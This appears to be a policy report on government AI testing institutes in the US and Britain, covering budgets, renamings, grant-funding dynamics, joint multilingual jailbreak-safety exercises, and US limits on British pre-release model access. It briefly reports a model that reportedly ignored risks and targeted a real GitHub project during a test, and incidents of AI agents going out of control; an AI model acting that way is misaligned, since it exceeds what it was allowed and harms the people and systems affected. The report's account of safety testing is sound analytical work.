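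| Fall's resignation | July 2026 | Commerce Department confirmation | None given |
| Loss of partners' confidence | 2025–2026 | Mostly inference, and new agreements count against it | None |
| Reporting to the White House | October–November 2026 | Unnamed current and former officials | An unnamed White House official cites poor coordination |

CAISI gained three major partners in the about 17 months between the revocation and the halt. A more immediate cause of the halt was the order of 2 June, which the administration issued as models such as Mythos became able to carry out cyberattacks. A president who had kept Biden's order might also have given security agencies more say at that point. But the earlier history does explain why CAISI was easy to overrule. It had no legal duties it could cite when the White House told it to take down an announcement or keep a report private.

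### Closer to the White House

CAISI changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed a September order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* identifies the order as Executive Order 14434 and adds that security, privacy and purchasing rules stay the same under the new term.

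The second renaming therefore matters less than the first. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes an office that makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The office must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is awkward because foreign regulators might want it as a partner.

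A change in who supervises the office could have larger effects. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the office six months earlier. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department were the reason for bringing the office's leaders closer to where the president's staff make decisions on AI.

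The Associated Press confirmed part of this in November. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

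Critics fear that the president's staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. He worried that this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House cyber office declined to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The refusal supports the complaint about secrecy, but it is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

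Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money, though no extra money has appeared so far. The Mythos episode lends some support to their view, because CAISI had tested the model and still had little say. Staff who work beside the people making such decisions might be heard. Both sides could be right, since an office can gain influence inside government while outsiders lose the means to check its work.

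### The budget and a possible statute

CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI. The ratios differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that CAISI is spending over two years. IFP, a think tank that supports a larger CAISI, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the AI Action Plan gives it on American readiness for AI.

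The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would authorise $20 million. Lawmakers wanted to authorise more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the office out of NIST and have it license the independent organisations that audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As of July nobody had introduced the draft as a bill, and most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state laws.

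Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would protect it from political influence and help it recruit. The smaller bill would make the office harder to abolish, because a president would need Congress to do it. It would do less to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026, because a president could probably still remove a director after four days and, unless the final text required publication, keep the office's findings private.

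## How public money becomes the capacity to test models and fund research

A testing institute has to turn its budget into usable work before other countries gain anything from working with it. It has to hire people who understand the newest models and give them enough computing power. It then needs access from developers, and it has to produce results or methods that a foreign partner can use. A budget cut can prevent the first steps, but the later ones can fail even when the budget is intact. Britain's institute is the most useful case for tracing this process because it is large, publishes a good deal and has worked under three prime ministers.

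### From a budget line to a shared method

The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff. Its research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Money helps only if people with this kind of expertise will take government jobs. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) treats the shortage of skilled researchers as a bottleneck separate from the shortage of funds. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the manager of a fellowship for AI safety researchers warns that public institutions are not adding safety staff as fast as companies expand AI research. If companies keep raising pay, an institute with a steady budget will be able to employ fewer experts each year.

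The institute's computing power comes largely from a different part of the public budget than its own funding. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, many times its annual funding. DSIT (2026), the accounts of Britain's science and technology department, shows a £150.3 million rise in one unit's capital budget, mainly for that programme and for stakes in British AI companies. A government could slow the institute's work by cutting the computing programme, even if it left the institute's own budget alone.

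An institute gains access to models partly through its skill. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents credit British testers with finding vulnerabilities, and those findings give developers a reason to keep inviting them. Yet CAISI, the American institute, operates on an allocation of $10 million a year and has agreements with five major developers. American companies have reasons to cooperate with their own government that have little to do with the size of its testing budget. Britain has less power over these companies, so it has to offer more expertise. In 2026 it lost some access even though its budget was intact.

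Results lead to coordination only if partners can see and use them. The institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so partners can run the same tests in the same way. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, promised Parliament that the institute would share its research with allies. Secrecy can limit this sharing, because details of how a model helps with a cyberattack are also useful to attackers. A partner without its own specialists may also be unable to do much with what it receives.

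### What Britain has paid, and for which years

Four sums appear in accounts of the institute's funding, and it is easy to count some of the money twice. In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the institute that November. At the launch, ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade if the institute still needed it. The £100 million therefore seems to cover roughly the two financial years to March 2025. (British financial years run from April to March.)

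The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute until July 2026, published clearer figures, listing £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). The last four years total £240 million, the sum Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported when the government set departmental budgets in June 2025. An opinion piece in Mint says the institute got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. It does not say which years the £240 million covers, so a reader could reasonably think the institute received both at once.

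| Sum | Years it covers | How it relates to the other sums |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Apparently April 2023 to March 2025 | Start-up money for the taskforce and the early institute |
| £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | Separate from the £240 million |
| £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60 million in each of four years |
| £120 million | No stated period | An addition announced in October 2026 |

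The £240 million was a small cut, though it looked like a large new investment. Annual funding fell from £66 million to £60 million, or 9% in cash, which DSIT described as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025–26. In mid-2026, after the lower figure had taken effect, the institute's website still listed its funding as £66 million per financial year.

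The October 2026 Budget reversed that decline. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for the institute, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget itself confirmed the sum. Neither source gives a period for the funding, although the Treasury specified three years for a smaller grant to its AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million also covers three years, from April 2027, it will raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over ten years, it would add only £12 million a year. Adding it to the £66 million and the £240 million gives £426 million from April 2025 onwards, provided the £120 million is all new money and the government spends it.

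Several factors could explain the increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says the technology industry had asked for more money for the institute, partly because the institute gives Britain influence abroad. The Budget also came a month after Politico reported the American request to keep new models from British testers. Ministers said Britain could not rely entirely on technology from overseas, but they did not cite the request as the reason for the £120 million.

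The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The unit may help the institute respond to such incidents, but the two will probably compete to hire many of the same people.

### Three prime ministers and a new name

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute in November 2023. Labour won the July 2024 election, and Keir Starmer's government renamed the institute seven months later. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, but the institute survived. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told the House of Lords the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

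The institute had no more legal protection than CAISI. Its budget plan offered some stability, since the Treasury counts research as capital spending and had set capital budgets to 2029–30, a year beyond those for day-to-day costs. But DSIT called its figures a guide and reserved the right to move money away from work that disappointed it. In June 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that the institute was about to become an arm's-length body, separate from government, but Burnham instead brought it closer to the prime minister.

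A better explanation is that each government found the institute useful. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, so the party had no reason to close the body that tested those models. Kyle then presented the institute's work as necessary for economic growth and part of national security, both of which mattered to Starmer's government. The institute's chief technology officer also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave the institute direct access to Downing Street.

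Britain offers weak evidence on whether a testing institute can survive a hostile government. The American institute faced a new president whose party had promised to repeal his predecessor's AI order, but no British government since 2023 has taken office with a comparable promise.

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but it also describes some changes. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study issues such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Parliament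 that these had never been central to its work, and his department handled them elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute continued to research misinformation and the effects of AI on society after its name changed. Its later work mostly does not fit the interpretation in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, which took the new name as a narrowing away from those subjects. In mid-2026 the institute still listed the alignment and control of AI systems among its research subjects, along with human influence and society's resilience. In December 2025 its researchers and their co-authors published a large study of political persuasion in *Science*. They found that further training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

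Kyle had also told Parliament that the models themselves might become a source of danger, not just the people who misuse them. This mattered more to foreign partners than the name, since loss of control was one of the subjects they most wanted British help with. The clearest effects of the renaming were new work on crime and closer ties to the security services. Those ties may give the institute better information, but they may also make some of its findings harder to share.

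### The Alignment Project and developers' money

The institute also pays for research elsewhere. The UK government gave it a £5 million Challenge Fund for grants of up to £200,000 on subjects such as preventing misuse. Its largest research fund is the Alignment Project, which it launched in the summer of 2025 with about £15 million for research on how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend.

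By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the growth and about a fifth of the total. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries. Dividing the whole fund among them gives about £450,000 each, but the average was probably lower because DSIT planned a second round for that summer. Researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

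The other backers include the Australian AI Safety Institute, a Canadian research institute, British research agencies, several private donors, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. DSIT's announcement does not break down the remaining money by backer. Some of the £27 million may come from the British institute's own budget, so adding it to the £60 million a year could count some money twice.

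The Alignment Project improves coordination by supporting teams in countries whose governments may have no large programme of their own. A government that pays only for its own staff is limited to what they can discover. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. This is a good argument for a shared fund, because a company that paid the same researchers directly would have much more control over them.

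OpenAI and Anthropic have a conflict of interest because they make the products that these researchers study and that the British institute tests before release. Drug research gives some idea of the risk. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed studies that compared drug and device research with and without company sponsors. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. This comparison probably overstates the danger of biased results in the Alignment Project, because a drug trial evaluates the sponsor's own product, while most alignment research develops methods that any company might use.

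The choice of topics is a more likely problem. Developers have good reasons to pay for techniques that make their models more reliable, but less reason to pay for research that might show a product should not be sold. The fund's advisory board has seven members, most of them at universities. One works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, whom DSIT lists as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Both know the field well and neither could decide much alone, but a government that wants outsiders to trust the grants should publish who chose each project and which advisers stepped aside from the decision.

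Developers currently give the institute too little money to have much power over it. OpenAI's £5.6 million is a single contribution worth about 9% of one year's budget, and the institute could continue its tests without it. The larger risk may come from the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in credits for using their models. The companies set the price of those credits, so providing them may cost well below £200 million, but a lab that builds its methods around two companies' models will find it hard to do without those models.

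### American cuts since 2025

The United States has cut research money and staff at two agencies that matter to AI safety: NIST, which houses CAISI, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF pays for much of the basic computing research at American universities. In 2023, with help from private donors, it began a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data.

In February 2025 the NSF dismissed 168 employees, about a tenth of its staff, and rehired roughly half within weeks. That spring it cancelled more than 1,500 grants. NIST dismissed several dozen recent hires in early 2025 and lost several hundred people over the year, many of whom accepted offers to resign or retire early. It is unclear how many of them worked on AI. These losses are consistent with weaker American support for joint testing, but CAISI's evaluations continued and there is no direct evidence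 that the departures stopped any particular test.

The administration wanted to go much further, and for 2026 it asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion and to take $325 million from NIST. Congress refused most of the NSF cut and approved $8.75 billion in January 2026.

Approving the money did not ensure that researchers received it. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a July hearing at which members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration was holding up and complained of large gaps between planned spending and actual allocations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that he did not know the details and that the NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. A foreign partner who looked only at the vote in Congress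 would have seen a cut of about 3% and missed most of the disruption.

Kratsios also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, although Congress has the final say and had just rejected much larger cuts. At the same hearing he promised $5 billion for AI in science, but the money will come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. It is meant for using AI to make scientific discoveries, not for making AI safe, so federal spending on "AI research" could rise while grants for safety research fall.

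A proposed rule would make these grants harder to rely on by letting political appointees, instead of the scientists who review proposals, decide which research the government funds. Kratsios defended the rule as a way to support bolder ideas and said the NSF would still choose on merit. Thousands of scientists objected. If the rule takes effect, each change of president could change which long projects survive. Reversal risk would then affect not only agreements between governments but also the researchers who carry them out.

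### Why restoring the money does not undo the cut

Research grants usually last several years, so an agency has already promised most of this year's budget to earlier winners. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (2012), used simple equations to show that a small change in the budget therefore causes a proportionally much larger change in the money available to new applicants. The NIH is the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

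Suppose an agency can pay for 400 four-year grants at a time. In a normal year it continues 300 grants and awards 100 new ones. If it loses 10% of its budget for one year but keeps paying for its existing grants, the whole cut falls on new ones.

| Year | Grants the budget can support | Continuing grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Year of the cut | 360 | 300 | 60 |
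| Money restored | 400 | 260 | 140 |
| One year later | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Two years later | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Three years later | 400 | 340 | 60 |

A 10% cut reduces new grants by 40%. When the money returns, the agency makes 40 more awards than usual, but some people who missed out a year earlier may have found other work. The extra awards are still using up money three years later, so new applicants face a second shortage although nobody has cut the budget again. An agency can soften this by changing the length of its grants or setting money aside. Cancelling existing grants, as the NSF did, spreads the loss to researchers who thought their funding was safe.

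Grants can become scarce after a boom even if the budget is never cut. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, increasing it by about 15% a year. In the same simple model, if growth of 15% a year suddenly stops, new grants fall by 34% the next year, because the agency still has to pay for the many grants it awarded during the boom. After 2003 the NIH budget grew more slowly than prices, while more researchers were applying because universities had hired people and built laboratories. The share of applications that won NIH research grants fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen drew on this episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) to argue for slower, steadier increases.

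The best evidence on how funding gaps affect laboratory staff comes from grants that the NIH renewed late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) links university payments to tax and census records. It compares staff in laboratories whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with staff in laboratories whose funding continued, before and after the renewal date. In laboratories that relied on a single large grant, an interruption raised the chance that a person no longer had a job in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%. About half of those people seem to have left the country for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues without an interruption. Students and early-career researchers were affected most. The laboratories did eventually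 get their money, so this is close to a direct test of whether a later payment makes up for a gap.

Other research suggests that losing a grant sometimes matters little. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren compared applicants who narrowly won NIH grants with applicants who narrowly missed them. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One reason is that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. That is harder when a whole agency cuts back, because other researchers have less funding to share. The applicants were also project leaders, who tend to have more options than the junior staff in Tham and colleagues' study.

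Private money can fill part of the gap, but it may change the research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) followed researchers at 22 American universities after large, temporary federal cuts in their narrow fields. The researchers published less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and of higher quality. They also took more private funding and produced more patents, which companies more often owned. If the same happened in AI safety, a federal cut would push university researchers to seek money from the developers whose models they are supposed to examine independently.

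None of these studies covers AI safety, where funding gaps could be less or more harmful than in medicine because researchers who lose a university grant can often get a well-paid job at an AI developer. They may continue to do safety research there, but the company can decide what to publish, and foreign partners may lose a collaborator. Long projects are the most exposed to funding gaps. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate areas of safety and security research, and they rated eight areas as very important but unlikely to advance much with $10 million over two years. These include protecting finished models from theft and working out how a model reasons internally. The list is a rough guide, because only a few people rated some of the areas. Tests for dangerous abilities scored well on both importance and expected progress, which suggests that a short grant can do more for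 testing than for the eight slower areas.

The boom at the NIH also shows the risk of a temporary funding increase. If Britain spends its extra £120 million evenly over the three years to March 2030 and the annual budget then returns to £60 million, the institute will lose 40% of its funding in a single year, just after training the people it hired.

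## What happens when the leading AI country withdraws from shared work

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A foreign testing institute can examine their unreleased models only if they consent. The US government can forbid access through export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It can also ask companies to refuse access, and a company that sells to federal agencies and fears new export controls has good reason to comply. When the United States pulls back from joint testing, its partners may therefore lose access to the models as well as the help of American testers.

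Even with only open models, other institutes would still see each new level of hacking ability, though several months late. They could also pay for closed models once those go on sale, but the public versions refuse many of the requests that testers need to make. Some models never go on general sale. Anthropic, for instance, restricts its Mythos models to selected organisations because the models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

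### The summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Britain began the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed that advanced models could cause serious harm and that governments should study the risks together. A smaller group, which included the United States but not China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test models before release. The summit also led to a shared scientific report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the work of about 100 experts, and thirty countries sent representatives to advise them, according to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*.

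| Summit | Main result | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement, safety commitments by 16 companies and a plan for a network of institutes | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement. China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India. The United States and Britain declined |
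| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain |
| Geneva, 2027 | Planned | |

At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain refused to sign the summit statement, complaining that it gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Rachovitsa treats the refusal as a turn toward American priorities. The timing supports her, since Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name within days. But British ministers said they wanted clearer governance, not less of it as Vance did.

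A year later the Trump administration was willing to sign the New Delhi declaration, which committed it to little. The declaration is voluntary and deals mostly with access to AI, skills and economic development. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. That month the United States also declined to back the second edition of Bengio's report, although it had supported the first.

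Over these four summits the agenda moved from severe risks toward jobs, investment and development. The original agenda lost its most powerful supporter when the US government changed in January 2025, but that explains only part of the shift. France had already named its meeting the "AI Action Summit" and widened the programme before Trump won the November 2024 election, and India had its own reasons to emphasise development.

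### The Network's joint tests without the Americans

The Network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, with the United States as chair. American, British and Singaporean testers had just led its first joint exercise, mainly to find out whether different institutes would get comparable results from the same model. The participants tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, on answering questions from a given text without inventing facts, and on its abilities in several languages.

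Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025, which tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Testers gave them more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The testers also had an AI model grade the answers, and how reliable it was compared with human graders varied too. An institute that tested only in English, or relied only on automatic grading, would have missed these differences.

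Rachovitsa writes that the United States took part in neither this exercise nor the third one, on AI agents, in July 2025. The published reports on both exercises list representatives of the other nine members and none from the United States. The American government has not explained either absence. The second exercise took place while the administration was changing and nobody knew whether the American institute would survive, so its staff may have been unable to commit. By July 2025 the institute had a new name and a mission that included representing the United States abroad, so its absence from the third exercise looks more like a choice.

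In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and they continued to work together under Trump. Britain therefore kept the most valuable part of the relationship. Countries such as Kenya and Australia, by contrast, learn only what the United States and Britain choose to share about their joint tests.

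The American absence did little visible damage to the joint exercises. The second was larger than the first, and the third took on a harder subject. The first two used open models, so nobody needed American permission to run them. American testers might have improved the later exercises, but nine members ran them without American help. The Network has not yet shown that it could run such an exercise on an unreleased American model without that help.

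According to Rachovitsa, the United States and Britain also proposed, unsuccessfully, to rename the Network. She quotes the director of South Korea's institute, who responded to the new American and British policies by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In December 2025, however, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator.

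The other members may have dropped the word "safety" to keep the United States involved, and it did remain a member. But the new name also describes the joint exercises fairly well, since they were mostly about how to measure what models do. No public record shows which members changed their minds or why.

### How Britain lost and regained early access

In June 2026 the American government, citing national security, used export controls to restrict who could have Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic had to suspend access to them. A Bloomberg story in Business Standard describes the restriction as a block on releasing the models to any foreign national. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government had lifted the controls by 30 June. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but at first it restored Mythos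 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access to it, though similar American bodies did get access. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, and British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

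Later that month, the White House reportedly asked that new models go to American testers before British ones. According to ITPro, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Bloomberg reported that the administration wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. An Armenian article on mitk.am says more specifically that American testers first had to confirm that the models posed no threat to American systems. This is a reasonable concern, because if a model can find flaws in government software, American agencies may want to fix those flaws before anyone abroad learns of them. But a senior American official told Politico that the policy applied because "they're American companies", which is a claim to priority regardless of the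 danger.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the American request was also why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. That is possible, because the same official said the government had applied the policy to every new frontier model. However, UK AISI got early access to GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Either American testers had already cleared Astra, or the government did not apply the policy as consistently as the official claimed.

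The evidence for the request is fairly good, though all of it comes from anonymous sources. Politico cited its own sources and the senior American official, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Accounts from both governments are harder to dismiss than a single leak. It is less clear what the companies did. OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic did not immediately respond, so neither has publicly confirmed that it complied.

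Making British testers wait until an American review ends can matter almost as much as banning them. Suppose a company has a model ready for outside testers six weeks before release, and the American review takes 30 days, the longest head start in the voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June. British testers would then have 12 days before release. If the company allowed only four weeks for outside testing, they would get the model after its release, and the public would already be using it before the company could fix any problems they found.

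On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported the reversal, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. By saying "retain", he could announce a success without admitting that Britain had lost anything. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, according to The Straits Times.

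Britain now has early access to at least some new American models. Narayan told Bloomberg he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation. On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published a joint review of how Mythos 5 had behaved in a test in July, so they were still examining one of Anthropic's restricted models together. But the review covered an older model and a test from before the dispute, and it does not show that Britain ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan's reported remarks also do not make clear whether American testers still go first. Access remains voluntary, and another White House request could interrupt it again.

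### What other governments did

Britain and other "middle powers", countries with some influence but much less than the United States or China, have tried to build cooperation that depends less on Washington. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI at the UN General Assembly in September. He proposed a single set of global principles and standards, which he wants to make the main subject of Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". News of the American request came out the same week.

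Britain had to decide how far to pursue shared work on AI safety without the United States, its closest ally. According to mitk.am, a person familiar with the government's thinking said Burnham wanted more international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements at that point would alienate the White House. Caution was also risky. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, feared that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of a coordinating role if they could. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said the government would find it hard to defend voluntary testing at home if the leading companies stopped cooperating.

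Finland and Norway were less cautious. On 21 September their leaders published a joint statement, whose full text appears in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It was signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. News reports often misattribute it to 22 countries. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

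The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain capability levels.

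The word "mandatory" overstates what the leaders committed to. They asked companies to include testing in their protocols but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds later.

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would prefer an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*. He left open whether it would belong to the UN so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone. Norway's prime minister hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject. Copying the atomic agency would be difficult because it began with an American proposal in 1953, while a new AI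 agency would have to inspect mostly American companies without their government's support.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States should enforce their existing laws and hold developers liable. European regulators could do their part without waiting for the United States.

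Britain signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Early reports and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, lists nine states among the signatories, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository for testing tools and results. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, joined the discussions but did not sign.

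The Paris Call mentions the Finnish and Norwegian statement approvingly, but its signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing warnings would help. That made it easier for a cautious government to sign. Britain signed four weeks after it reportedly regained access to American models, so it may also have worried less about annoying the White House, although no British official has given this as a reason.

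The table compares the Network's members. The September column shows who signed when Finland and Norway published their statement, which remains open to others.

| Network member | Second and third joint exercises | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | yes | yes | no |
| Canada | yes | yes | yes |
| EU | yes | yes, through the Commission's president | no |
| France | yes | no | yes |
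| Japan | yes | no | yes |
| Kenya | yes | yes | no |
| Singapore | yes | yes | no |
| South Korea | yes | no | no |
| United Kingdom | yes | no | yes |
| United States | no | no | no |

Eight of the ten members have signed at least one of the two texts. These eight could take over much of what the United States contributed to common methods, translation and the exchange of results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris Call, so American companies can cooperate with foreign governments even when their own government does not take part.

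None of this replaces early access to American models. In the Paris Call, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that delayed Britain's access at the White House's request could still claim to have kept its promise.

The AI Act gives the EU more power over developers than other middle powers have. But a company can avoid that power by keeping a model off the European market, as it might if the US government allowed sales only to American customers. Middle powers would have more influence if they jointly required testing before a model could be sold in any of their markets. Neither the September statement nor the Paris Call commits them to do this.

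### The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization

The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) could help measure how much lost funding other countries can replace. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and it took effect a year later. The United States had been the largest contributor, providing about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023.

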